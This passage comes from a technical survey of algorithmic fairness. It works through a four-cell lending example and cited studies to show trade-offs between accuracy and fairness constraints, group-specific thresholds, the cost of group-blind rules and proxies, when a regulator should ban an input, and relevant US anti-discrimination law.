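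For example, suppose the bank uses the merged cells to make 70 loans. It accepts all 50 people in the top cell and picks 20 at random from the merged cell. On average, half of those 20 are from B, B gets 20 loans in total, and 50 of the 70 borrowers repay. If the bank instead ranks the 20 members of B who have a score of 0.6 just below the top cell, B gets 30 loans and 52 borrowers repay.

This improved rule ranks members of B ahead of members of A with the same score, so the bank can't use it where the law forbids that. It also differs from ranking everyone by their original score, which can give B fewer loans than the merged cells do. If the bank makes 100 loans, B gets 30 under the original scores and 35 under the merged cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example, in which the full model is less equitable than a simple one at some admission rates.

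Their other theorem is that if a group-blind simplification puts people with different values in the same cell, splitting the cells by group makes the ranking more efficient and less equitable. With the original four cells, a bank that wants only accuracy has no reason to look at a person's group. After merging, it does, because 52 percent of A's members in the merged cell would repay and only 48 percent of B's. The most accurate group-aware rule accepts A's members in that cell and rejects B's. As the table shows, this raises accuracy by only 0.01 but widens the gap in selection rates from 0.30 to 0.80.

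Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly after localities adopted such policies. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race.

### Group-balanced and group-skewed inputs

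Liang and colleagues study how the features shape the frontier between group A's error and group B's error. Their model allows any loss function and any distribution of features, labels and groups. The achievable pairs of errors form a closed convex set. Three points in this set determine the frontier's shape: the one with the lowest error for A, the one with the lowest error for B, and the one with the smallest gap between the two errors.

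The features are skewed towards A if A's error is lower than B's at A's best point and no higher than B's at B's best point. The definition for B is the same with the groups swapped. If the features are skewed towards neither group, they are group-balanced.

The cells that pair A's 0.8 members with B's 0.2 members are balanced. A's best group-blind rule gives errors of 0.30 in A and 0.70 in B, and B's best rule gives the reverse. Mixing the two rules gives every pair of errors on the line between these points. This line is the frontier, and it is also the ordinary Pareto frontier. It includes the equal-error point (0.50, 0.50), so errors can be equalized without leaving the line. With balanced features, fairness can therefore never justify a change that raises both groups' errors.

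For a skewed case, keep the four scores but distribute people differently:

| Score | People in A | People in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 |

Both groups have a base rate of 0.50, but A's scores are more spread out. Accepting the top two cells is best for both groups and gives errors of 0.24 in A and 0.36 in B. No group-blind rule can lower either error, so the Pareto frontier is a single point with a gap of 0.12. A group-blind rule can narrow the gap only by making worse decisions in cells where they raise A's error more than B's. Each rejection in the 0.8 cell adds the same expected error, and four in five of the people rejected there belong to A. If the bank rejects two-thirds of that cell, both groups have an error of 0.40.

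The fairness-accuracy frontier includes this whole stretch, from (0.24, 0.36) to (0.40, 0.40), along which both errors rise while the gap falls. In general, when features are skewed, the entire Pareto frontier lies on one side of the line of equal errors. The gap on the Pareto frontier is smallest at the disadvantaged group's best point, and the fairness-accuracy frontier continues from there to the point with the smallest achievable gap. Liang and colleagues show that one can trace this frontier by starting from the advantaged group's best rule and reversing decisions cell by cell. The reversals start with the cells where the two groups need different decisions, and in each stage the order depends on how much a reversal changes one group's error relative to the other's.

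Group-aware rules have a simpler achievable set, a rectangle, because each group's error can vary independently. In the skewed example, the frontier runs from (0.24, 0.36) to (0.36, 0.36), so A's error rises while B's stays at its lowest possible value. The bank can therefore equalise the errors at 0.36 instead of 0.40.

Skew can arise when the same relationship between features and outcome holds in both groups but the outcome is noisier in one. Liang and colleagues prove this for squared error and cite two real cases of unequal information. Health-care costs predict medical needs better for White patients than for Black patients, and SAT scores predict college grades better for high-income students than for low-income ones. If the noise is the same but the groups need different prediction formulas, the features are balanced. If group membership adds nothing once the features are known, as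 in the original example, the frontier is either a single point or skewed. Liang and colleagues also ask when a regulator should ban an input, which depends on whether the features are balanced or skewed.

### Two health datasets

Liang and colleagues tested these ideas on two sets of medical records. The first covers 48,784 patients of a large academic hospital, with 149 variables on demographics, illnesses, costs, test results and medication. The task was to predict which patients would have more than six active chronic illnesses the following year. The second contains 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, and the task was to predict whether they would return to hospital. The researchers trained a separate random forest on each group and measured each forest's errors on both groups, using held-out data.

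| Dataset | Rule that is best for | Error in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illness | Black patients | Black 4.2%, White 1.9% |
| Chronic illness | White patients | Black 4.9%, White 1.8% |
| Diabetes | Women | Women 39.3%, men 39.4% |
| Diabetes | Men | Women 39.3%, men 39.3% |

In the chronic-illness data, Black patients have the higher error even under the rule that is best for them, so the features are skewed towards White patients. A statistical test supports this (p < 0.0001). Among linear classifiers, the two groups' best points are also close together. Along most of the frontier, therefore, a smaller gap between the groups' error rates means more errors in both groups.

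Severe illness is more common among the Black patients in the data, so the skew doesn't necessarily mean that the records describe them poorly. A rule that predicts severe illness for nobody would be wrong about 6 percent of Black patients and 2 percent of White patients. When the label is this rare, the group with the higher base rate is likely to have more errors under any realistic rule.

In the diabetes data, all four errors are nearly the same, so there is hardly any conflict between fairness and accuracy, or between men and women. For linear classifiers, there was strong evidence that the two groups' errors were within one percentage point of each other at both best points. The evidence was weaker for random forests, where the result was significant only at the 10 percent level.

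Such estimates come from a sample, so an apparent skew might be due to chance. In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liu and Molinari (2024) showed how to estimate the whole frontier and test claims about it. They describe the achievable set by how far it extends in each direction, which they calculate from estimates of each group's average loss under each decision. The method assumes that the features are continuous, so a designer with discrete features must first add a little noise to them, which slightly garbles them. For balanced features, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* traces the frontier by varying a single weight between 0 and 1.

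### Worse data about one group

Missing data about one group makes its scores less spread out. Suppose the bank loses the records of half of B's members, chosen at random, and knows only that they belong to B. Those members all get a score of 0.4, B's base rate, so the most accurate rule rejects them. B's selection rate falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and its TPR from 0.50 to 0.25, but overall accuracy falls only from 0.70 to 0.675.

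The loss is larger under equalized odds, because A must match B's lower ROC curve. The best accuracy under the constraint falls from 0.667 to 0.583.

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on two standard datasets. Adult contains census data on income, and the groups were women and men. In COMPAS, the groups were Black and White defendants. They erased each feature of each person with a probability of 10, 50 or 70 percent for women and Black defendants, and always 10 percent for men and White defendants. They filled each blank with the most common value of that feature and computed their upper bound on accuracy for each permitted level of violation of equalized odds.

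The bound fell as the gap in missing data grew, and so did the accuracy of classifiers that the researchers trained with an existing method for meeting fairness constraints. They trained and tested on the same full dataset to remove sampling error, so the decline comes from the limited information in the remaining features, not from having too few examples.

Filling the blanks with the most common value may explain part of the decline. A classifier can't distinguish a filled blank from a real answer, so people with missing data fall into the same cells as people who truly have that value. This is a garbling, so a classifier that could see which values were missing would do at least as well. Real data is also rarely missing at random. If people with poor credit were more likely to leave a question blank, the blank would help predict the label.

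When a bank's scores for one group fall in a narrow range, the bank often can't tell whether its data on that group are poor or the group's outcomes are harder to predict. Garg and colleagues define information loss as the information content of the true probabilities minus that of the score, but the true probabilities are unknown. If we assume they have the same distribution in both groups, we can compare the losses by comparing the information content of the scores.

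Without that assumption, the bank can look for a second source of information. Garg and colleagues combine two calibrated scores by putting people with the same pair of scores in one cell and using that cell's share of positives as their new score. If this splits an old cell into parts with different shares of positives, as the new feature did with B's third cell, the old score lacked information that helps predict the outcome. If no old cell splits this way, the group may still be more predictable than it looks, because a third source might split one.

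## Which thresholds reach the frontier?

For a fixed set of features, the rules on the frontier usually set a separate score threshold for each group, provided that they may use group membership and the aim is to limit one measure of disparity. A short calculation gives the thresholds.

### Putting a price on the gap

Suppose a bank wants high accuracy and a small gap in selection rates, and group A has the higher rate. The bank can put a price λ on the gap and maximise

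accuracy − λ × (A's selection rate − B's selection rate)

Each person contributes to this total separately, so the bank can decide person by person. Accepting someone with score p is correct with probability p, and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − p. Accepting them instead of rejecting them therefore adds 2p − 1 correct decisions on average, or (2p − 1)/N to accuracy in a population of N people.

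If the person belongs to A, accepting them also raises A's selection rate by one divided by the number of people in A, which is 1 / (N × A's population share). The bank should accept them if the gain in accuracy is larger than λ times this increase:

2p − 1 > λ / (A's population share)

Accepting a member of B narrows the gap, so the sign of the penalty reverses. Solving for p gives the two thresholds:

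threshold for A = 1/2 + λ / (2 × A's population share)

threshold for B = 1/2 − λ / (2 × B's population share)

As long as A's rate is at least as high as B's, the resulting rule is on the frontier for any positive λ. A rule with a smaller gap and the same accuracy, or higher accuracy and the same gap, would have a higher total, but this rule already has the highest possible total. Raising λ moves the classifier along the frontier towards demographic parity.

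In the running example each group is half the population, so the thresholds are 1/2 + λ and 1/2 − λ. The decisions don't change while λ is below 0.1, because no cell has a score strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. At λ = 0.1 the thresholds reach 0.6 and 0.4, and the bank becomes indifferent between accepting and rejecting people in A's 0.6 cell and B's 0.4 cell. Rejecting one person from A's cell, or accepting one from B's, means 0.2 fewer correct decisions out of 200 and narrows the gap by 0.01. Accuracy therefore falls by one percentage point for each 0.1 of gap removed. Removing the whole gap of 0.40 lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.66.

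Population shares matter when one group is much smaller. Suppose A had nine times as many members as B, and each group's distribution across the cells stayed the same. One decision would then change B's selection rate nine times as much as A's, so B's threshold would move nine times as far. Accepting all of B's 0.4 cell and a quarter of its 0.2 cell, while leaving A's decisions unchanged, would achieve parity with the smallest loss.

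### Why cells force randomisation

At λ = 0.1 the thresholds fall exactly on two cells, and the formula doesn't determine whether to accept them. If the bank must accept or reject each cell as a whole, A's selection rate can be 0.40 or 0.70 and B's can be 0.30 or 0.60, so no combination gives parity.

The bank can reach parity by rejecting A's 0.6 cell and accepting each member of B's 0.4 cell with probability 1/3, which gives both groups a selection rate of 0.40. It could also accept all of B's 0.4 cell and each member of A's 0.6 cell with probability 2/3, for a common rate of 0.60. The bank can reach any common rate from 0.40 to 0.60 with the same accuracy of 0.66.

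Some deterministic rules satisfy parity exactly, but they are less accurate. One of the best accepts A's 0.8 cell and B's 0.8 and 0.4 cells, which gives both groups a selection rate of 0.40. It rejects B's 0.6 cell while accepting the lower-scoring 0.4 cell, and its accuracy is 0.62. In this example, avoiding the lottery lowers accuracy by as much as imposing parity does.

*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proves that, in a broad class of problems, the best fair rule sets one threshold for each group and may randomise at that threshold.

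### The shape of the trade-off

With continuous scores, the thresholds move smoothly, and the error rate rises faster the further they move to meet the fairness constraint. Suppose A's scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, and B's between 0 and 0.8. The base rates are again 0.60 and 0.40.

| λ | Thresholds (A, B) | Selection rates (A, B) | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.7125 |
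| 0.05 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.5625, 0.4375 | 0.125 | 0.709 |
| 0.1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 |

Closing the first half of the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, and closing the second half lowers it by about 0.9 more. The first decisions to change are for people with scores close to 1/2, whose outcomes the bank can predict hardly better than a coin toss. Later changes affect people whose outcomes are easier to predict. In the four-cell example, the loss of accuracy per unit of gap closed is constant only because everyone affected has a score exactly 0.1 away from 1/2.

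*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, by Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, proves that this curve is convex for any linear disparity measure, meaning one that adds up a fixed contribution from each accepted person. The curve is convex because a designer can mix two rules at random. The mixture's accuracy and gap lie between those of the two rules, and the best rule at that gap is at least as accurate as the mixture.

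Zeng and colleagues also give a general form for the most accurate rule under such a measure, which they call the fair Bayes-optimal classifier. It accepts a person when

score > 1/2 + (λ/2) × weight

A person's weight is how much accepting them widens the gap, multiplied by the size of the population. For the gap in selection rates, each member of A has weight 1/(A's share of the population) and each member of B has weight −1/(B's share of the population), which gives the thresholds above. If the two kinds of mistake have different costs, the lender's own cut-off replaces 1/2. Group-blind rules have the same form, but each applicant's weight then depends on how likely they are to belong to each group.

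Zeng and colleagues show that raising λ never widens the gap, so once the scores are known, a designer can easily find the right λ by binary search. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, also derived the thresholds by trading off a performance measure against a fairness measure. An earlier version, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), notes that changing the trade-off doesn't require retraining, because the estimated scores stay the same and only the thresholds move.

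### Thresholds for equal opportunity

For equal opportunity, the penalty is λ times the gap in true positive rates. Accepting a member of A with score p adds p actual positives on average, so it raises A's TPR by p divided by the number of positives in A. A person with a high score therefore affects the gap more than a person with a low score. The bank should accept a member of A if

2p − 1 > λ × p / (A's positives as a share of the whole population)

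Rearranging this gives

threshold for A = 1 / (2 − λ / (A's positives as a share of the population))

threshold for B = 1 / (2 + λ / (B's positives as a share of the population))

In the example, A's positives are 30 percent of the population and B's are 20 percent. At λ = 0.1 the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as for demographic parity, but the gap to remove is smaller, at 0.33 instead of 0.40, so accuracy falls to 0.667 instead of 0.66. If the bank rejects A's 0.6 cell, it accepts members of B's 0.4 cell with probability 1/9, instead of 1/3 under demographic parity. For equal false positive rates, the same calculation works with 1 − p and each group's negatives.

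Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues give an explicit expression for the equal-opportunity thresholds and a way to estimate them. They use labelled data to learn the score and unlabelled data to set the thresholds. They don't need labels in the second stage because they can estimate from the scores how many of the people a threshold would accept are positive.

### A proof by swapping people

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved without a Lagrange multiplier that group thresholds are optimal. For demographic parity, they showed that once the common selection rate is fixed, a decision maker does best by selecting the highest-scoring people in each group until that rate is reached.

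Suppose the two groups must have equal false positive rates, and a rule accepts A's 0.8 and 0.4 cells but rejects its 0.6 cell. The 0.4 cell has 8 positives and 12 negatives, and the 0.6 cell has 18 positives and 12 negatives. Accepting the 0.6 cell instead of the 0.4 cell therefore adds 10 true positives without changing A's false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that such a swap is available whenever a rule isn't a threshold rule within each group. The swap also works if the false positive rates may differ by a set amount, because it doesn't change either group's rate.

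They assume that the scores have a density that is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the share of the population at any single score is zero. This guarantees that the best rule is deterministic and unique. But with the four cells, many rules tie for the best accuracy, 0.66, and all of them randomise.

### What the thresholds cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues compared several constraints on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850 and cover four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and Black. A person counted as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

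The lender in the study breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers repay. A loan to someone who defaults therefore costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. This level of risk corresponds to a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. The table gives the highest profit under each constraint as a share of the maximum.

| Constraint | Rule | Profit kept |
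|---|---|---|
| None | In each group, lend above the credit score at which 82 percent don't default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One credit-score cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One cut-off per group, with equal TPRs | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two cut-offs per group, with random decisions between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One cut-off per group, with equal selection rates | 69.8% |

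The unconstrained lender uses different credit-score cut-offs for different groups because the same score corresponds to different default rates across groups. Each cut-off corresponds to the same 82 percent probability of repayment. The race-blind lender ignores the differences between groups and earns only 0.7 percent less profit than the unconstrained lender.

The constraints differ far more in cost here than in the four-cell example. Equal opportunity costs 7.2 percent of the profit, and demographic parity costs 30.2 percent. Equalized odds costs 19.8 percent because the lender can no longer benefit from the scores predicting default better for white borrowers.

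The constraints also change who gets loans. Among applicants who would not default, Black applicants are much less likely than others to get a loan with no constraint or a race-blind cut-off, and more likely under demographic parity. The equal-opportunity cut-offs lie between those for maximum profit and those for demographic parity.

The profits are those of a hypothetical lender. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account, rather than default on new loans, because the higher default rate makes the differences between the constraints easier to see. At the same credit score, the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2 percent. A lender with a different break-even point would keep different shares of its profit under the constraints.

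Corbett-Davies and colleagues made a similar calculation for pretrial detention in Broward County. They trained their own score for violent reoffending, using data on 3,377 defendants, and chose thresholds that would detain 30 percent of them. A single threshold would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Thresholds that equalise the detention rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9 percent, and 17 percent of those detained would be people the single threshold would release. Equalising false positive rates instead gives estimates of 7 and 14 percent.

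### When the best rule accepts the lower scores

All the rules so far accept the higher scores within each group. Wilms and Heitz show that this can change if a decision helps some people and harms others.

They give each of the four possible outcomes a value for the decision maker and a separate value for the person concerned. The fairness measure depends on the average value to the people in each group. Their first theorem covers a single group. Among all rules that give the group the same average value, the best one for the decision maker accepts either everyone above some threshold or everyone below it. The proof changes the acceptance probabilities at two scores together so that the group's average value stays the same. If the rule isn't a threshold rule of either kind, some such change makes the decision maker better off.

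The second theorem follows from the first. If a group-aware rule doesn't use a threshold in one group, the designer can replace its decisions there with a threshold rule that gives the group the same average value. The fairness measure stays the same and the decision maker gains, so the original rule wasn't on the frontier. Every Pareto-optimal rule is therefore a threshold rule in each group.

Wilms and Heitz describe these rules as deterministic, which is correct for continuous scores. Their proof divides the scores into bins, allows any acceptance probability in the bin that contains the threshold, and then makes the bins infinitely narrow. Cells of positive size can't be narrowed this way, so the four-cell example needs randomisation.

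Whether the rule accepts high or low scores depends on the values to the people concerned. In their illustration, the decision maker gains 1 from a correct acceptance, loses 0.5 from a mistaken one, and gets nothing from a rejection. They compare two sets of values for the people:

| Value to the person | Accepted, positive label | Accepted, negative label | Rejected | Average value if accepted with score p |
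|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance always helps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acceptance helps or harms | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2p − 1 |

With the first set, a group's average value is its selection rate, and only the usual thresholds are optimal. The second set could describe a treatment that saves patients who have a disease and causes severe side effects in those who don't. On average, acceptance then harms people with scores below 0.5 and helps those with scores above it. When the fairness measure covers everyone in a group, an upper-bound threshold can be optimal only if the average effect of acceptance switches between harm and benefit at some score between 0 and 1.

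A loan can also help or harm, since a default can leave the borrower worse off. Applied to the four cells, the second set of values gives these averages for each loan:

| Score | Bank's gain | Borrower's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Without a constraint, the bank accepts the top three cells and gains 60 in total. The average benefit is 0.26 in A and 0.04 in B, a gap of 0.22. To close this gap at the lowest cost, the bank makes three changes, starting with the cheapest:

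1. It accepts A's 0.2 cell. This costs the bank 2 and lowers A's average to 0.20, because the ten new borrowers will probably default.
2. It rejects B's 0.4 cell. This costs the bank 3 and raises B's average to 0.10.
3. It rejects about 17 of the 40 people in A's 0.8 cell. This costs the bank 11.7 and lowers A's average to 0.10.

In the last step, the bank rejects some of A's highest-scoring applicants because rejecting them removes the most benefit from A. Rejecting someone with a score of 0.8 costs the bank 0.7 and removes 0.6 of benefit. Rejecting someone with a score of 0.6 costs 0.4 but removes only 0.2, so the bank would have to reject three such people, at a cost of 1.2, for the same effect. The final rule lends to everyone in A's bottom three cells and 58 percent of its top cell, and the bank gains 43.3 in total. With ordinary thresholds in both groups, the bank could close the gap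 only by lending to about 17 people in A, all from the top cell, and would gain 26.7.

Wilms and Heitz find the same pattern in a synthetic population with continuous scores, where the average score is 0.45 in group 0 and 0.625 in group 1. They tried 1,000 thresholds per group in both directions, which gives four million rules. Along the frontier, both groups have ordinary thresholds until the gap has narrowed to 0.18, where the rule accepts everyone in group 1. To narrow the gap further, the rule rejects members of group 1, starting with the highest scores. Closing the gap completely means treating only the members of group 1 with scores below about 0.73, which excludes the 29 percent of the group who are most likely to need the treatment.

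This happens because the fairness measure is the difference between two averages. Lowering the better-off group's average by 0.06 reduces that difference as much as raising the worse-off group's average by 0.06, and the distribution of the benefit within a group doesn't affect it. A bank that instead wanted to raise the worse-off group's average would make only the second change. Wilms and Heitz's theorems also cover this aim, so the optimal rules would still be thresholds, but the bank would accept the higher scores in both groups.

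Upper-bound thresholds can also arise when every acceptance is equally valuable, if the constraint is on predictive values. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derive the best rules for groups that must have the same share of positives among the accepted, or among the rejected. An ordinary threshold can't bring the share of positives among the accepted below the group's base rate, which is the share when everyone is accepted. If the shared value across groups has to be lower than that, the rule must reject some of the people with the highest scores.

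Baumann and colleagues use the term sufficiency for the requirement that both shares be equal. Meeting it takes more complicated rules than a single threshold, and they find that these rules treat people within the same group unfairly in all groups but one. Wilms and Heitz's theorems don't cover sufficiency or equalized odds, because they allow only one fairness measure at a time.

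## What is lost when the classifier may not use group membership?

The two thresholds of the previous section work only if the bank knows which group an applicant belongs to. A group-blind rule can still narrow the gap in selection rates, but only by using the features as evidence of group membership.

### The best blind rule

Suppose again that the bank puts a price λ on the gap. Accepting someone with features x adds 2 × score − 1 correct decisions on average. The bank doesn't know the person's group, only the probabilities P(A|x) and P(B|x) that someone with these features belongs to A or to B. If P(A) and P(B) are the groups' shares of the population, the expected effect on the gap is proportional to P(A|x)/P(A) − P(B|x)/P(B). The bank should therefore accept x when

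2 × score − 1 ≥ λ × [P(A|x)/P(A) − P(B|x)/P(B)]

The expression in brackets is positive for features more typical of A and negative for features more typical of B. If the features determine the group, it equals 1/P(A) for members of A and −1/P(B) for members of B, and the rule becomes the pair of group thresholds. If the features carry no information about the group, it is zero, and every blind rule already selects both groups at the same rate.

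Menon and Williamson derive a rule of this kind and suggest a simple way to build it. The designer trains one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combines their outputs. This requires group labels for the training data. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* also assumes that these labels are available and does not address the harder case without them.

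The running example gives these values:

| Score of the cell | 2 × score − 1 | Chance of belonging to A | Expression in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

In every cell, the second column is exactly half the last one. Adding up the cells therefore gives, for every group-blind rule,

accuracy = 0.5 + (A's selection rate − B's selection rate) / 2

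A classifier that may not use group membership loses five percentage points of accuracy for each 0.1 it removes from the gap between the groups, while a group-aware rule loses one. At exact parity its accuracy is 0.50, which the bank could also get by rejecting everyone, compared with 0.66 for a group-aware rule.

The loss is this large because the score is the only feature, and the chance of repaying equals the chance of belonging to A in every cell. Anything the bank does to stop favouring A also stops it from favouring people who will repay. Menon and Williamson show more generally that the loss from a fairness constraint depends on how closely the two probabilities align. In one example, each person has a position between −1 and 1. People above 0 have a positive label, and people above some point t belong to the sensitive group. At t = 0 the label and the group coincide. As t rises, they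 differ for more people, and the loss from the constraint shrinks.

Equal opportunity reduces accuracy less than parity does here, but the best blind rule oddly accepts everyone in the 0.6 and 0.4 cells and only half of the people in the 0.8 cell. The bank turns away the other half, who are among its best applicants, because a score of 0.8 is strong evidence of belonging to A. Both groups then have a TPR of 0.70, and accuracy is 0.575, compared with 0.667 for a group-aware rule.

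### Adding a feature that predicts only the group

Suppose the bank also learns which of two supermarkets each applicant uses. In every cell, 80 percent of A's members use the first and 80 percent of B's members use the second. The choice has no bearing on repayment, so a bank that wants only accuracy has no use for it. Under demographic parity, the best blind rule uses it as follows:

| Score of the cell | First supermarket (A, B) | Second supermarket (A, B) |
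|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32, 2: accept | 8, 8: accept |
| 0.6 | 24, 4: reject | 6, 16: accept |
| 0.4 | 16, 6: reject | 4, 24: accept |
| 0.2 | 8, 8: reject | 2, 32: reject |

The rule accepts 50 people from each group and has an accuracy of 0.644, so using the supermarket as a proxy recovers most of the difference between 0.50 and 0.66. A weaker proxy recovers less. If only 60 percent of each group used its typical supermarket, the best accuracy under parity would be 0.564.

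Under this rule, four members of B with a score of 0.6 lose the loans they had under the original rule because they shop where A's members usually shop, while 24 members of B with a score of 0.4 get loans. A group-aware threshold rule would never approve someone while rejecting a higher-scoring member of the same group.

### Hair length and other proxies

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) object mainly to this reordering in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* They study "disparate learning processes", training methods that use group labels but produce a group-blind rule. They prove that such a rule is never more accurate than a pair of group thresholds with the same two selection rates, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

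Their first experiment uses 2,000 invented job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and the men averaged about 11 years of it and the women about 5. The women also tended to have longer hair. A method by Zafar and colleagues nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have had under the old practice, because their hair was short. Some long-haired men with too little experience gained jobs.

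The second experiment uses about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. Faculty had judged men and women suitable at almost the same rate, so the experiment simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only a little better than chance. The blind method switched 43 students from admission to rejection, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

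The blind method raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4 to 77.6 percent and could not raise it further. Using separate thresholds for each group raised the ratio to 78.3 percent at the same accuracy, and to about 100 percent with a further accuracy loss of less than one percent.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's. The thresholds in the last column give the same accuracy as the blind method.

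| Dataset | Protected group | No constraint | Blind method | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Marketing | Married people | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit default | Women | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employee attrition | Married people | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer attrition | Married people | 49 | 84 | 100 |

These differences overstate the loss from blindness, because the method by Zafar and colleagues only approximates the best blind rule. On the credit data, it lowered both the ratio and the accuracy (from 0.82 to 0.74), which an optimal method would never do. But neither the theorem nor the reordering depends on the method.

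Lipton and colleagues also warn that a blind rule gives its designer an incentive to collect features, such as the supermarket, that predict only group membership, because these can improve the rule. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the incentives such rules create can amplify the injustice the rules are meant to reduce. For example, a firm that hires by hair length penalises women who depart from the stereotype.

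### Group thresholds without the group

Wilms and Heitz examined what a blind model had learned. The model predicted high income in the Adult census records without using a person's sex. It was trained with Liu and Vicente's algorithm, which searches for good combinations of accuracy and disparity. Wilms and Heitz sorted people into 25 bands by their estimated probability of high income, then calculated the share of each sex that the model accepted in each band.

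At the model's most accurate setting, acceptance rose from almost nobody to almost everybody around a probability of 0.5 for both sexes. At a setting where selection rates differed by 0.05, the rise came at lower probabilities for one sex and at higher ones for the other. The model had approximated a separate threshold for each sex, though with gradual transitions.

Wilms and Heitz call this an anecdotal observation but expect it to generalise. The formula for the best blind rule supports that expectation when the other features predict the group well, because a method close to the frontier must then behave much like a pair of thresholds.

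### How much accuracy does blindness cost?

The cost varies greatly between populations. Hou and Zhang calculated the lowest possible error under equal opportunity for a simulated population with five features:

| Permitted gap in TPRs | Group-aware error | Group-blind error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.5% | 21.7% |
| 0.08 | 16.1% | 26.3% |

Tightening the limit hardly affects the group-aware rule but adds almost five percentage points to the blind rule's error. But on the Adult data, the trained classifiers had an error of 15.1 percent with or without access to sex when the permitted gap was 0.04. This is weak evidence that blindness adds little error, because the constraint had little effect there in either setting. Relaxing the limit to 0.10 lowered the error by only 0.1 percentage points.

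A blind rule is also harder to learn from limited data. Under equal opportunity, λ never exceeds 1 for a group-aware rule, however small the permitted gap. Hou and Zhang show that for a blind rule, λ grows in inverse proportion to the permitted gap in some populations. The blind rule multiplies its estimate of group membership by λ, so in those populations a smaller permitted gap magnifies any error in that estimate.

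### When should a regulator ban an input?

So far, the designer who cares about both accuracy and fairness has also chosen the classifier. Liang and colleagues consider a regulator who cares about both but must leave the choice of rule to a bank that cares only about accuracy. The regulator can restrict the rule's inputs by banning them, coarsening them or adding noise. This is often enough, because the regulator can get the bank to produce any achievable pair of error rates for the two groups that the bank prefers to deciding with no information.

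Their first result is that banning the use of group identity makes every regulator worse off if the other features are strictly group-balanced, meaning that each group's best rule gives it a strictly lower error than the other group. The example with the two middle cells merged is such a case. The best blind rules give an error of 0.34 in one group and 0.36 in the other, whereas a rule that uses group identity can give both groups an error of 0.34. If the features are skewed towards one group, at least one kind of regulator loses nothing from a ban. For instance, a regulator who wants only to minimise the larger of the two errors may do equally well with or without it.

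This result measures fairness by the gap in errors between groups. In the merged example, using group identity removes that gap but greatly widens the gap in selection rates, so a regulator who wants demographic parity might well prefer the ban. The result also assumes that the regulator can blur inputs differently for each group. A regulator who can only reveal or withhold group identity may do better by withholding it.

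The other result is about banning a different input, such as a test score, when the regulator can still use group identity. If the features are skewed, the ban hurts every regulator as long as the score would change the best decision for someone in the disadvantaged group. If the features are balanced, the score must change the best decision for someone in each group.

When the classifier may not use group membership, a regulator who puts equality first may prefer to ban an informative test. Liang and colleagues give an example in which half of each group would succeed and the only available input is a test that is always right about one group and right 60 percent of the time about the other. Banning the test gives both groups an error of 0.5. Allowing it gives errors of 0 and 0.4, which are lower for both groups but unequal, so this regulator prefers the ban. If the regulator may treat the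 groups differently, adding noise to the first group's scores can give both groups an error of 0.4, which is as equal as the ban and more accurate for both.

Liang and colleagues apply this to university admissions. Universities that care enough about equality have more reason to drop standardised tests if they are not allowed to consider race. If they are allowed to, a better policy is available, such as reporting scores only for outstanding students from the disadvantaged group. The admissions algorithm would then be blind to group membership, but two students with identical records could still get different results because of their group.

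### What the law allows

In the US, Section 703(l) of Title VII, added by the Civil Rights Act of 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is unclear whether a model that ranks CVs counts as such a test. Even if it does not, Section 703(a) bars discrimination in hiring on the same grounds, although the Supreme Court upheld limited voluntary affirmative-action plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987).

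The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex and marital status, except in special-purpose programmes that meet social needs. Outside such a programme, a bank that set the example's two thresholds by race or sex would very probably break the law.

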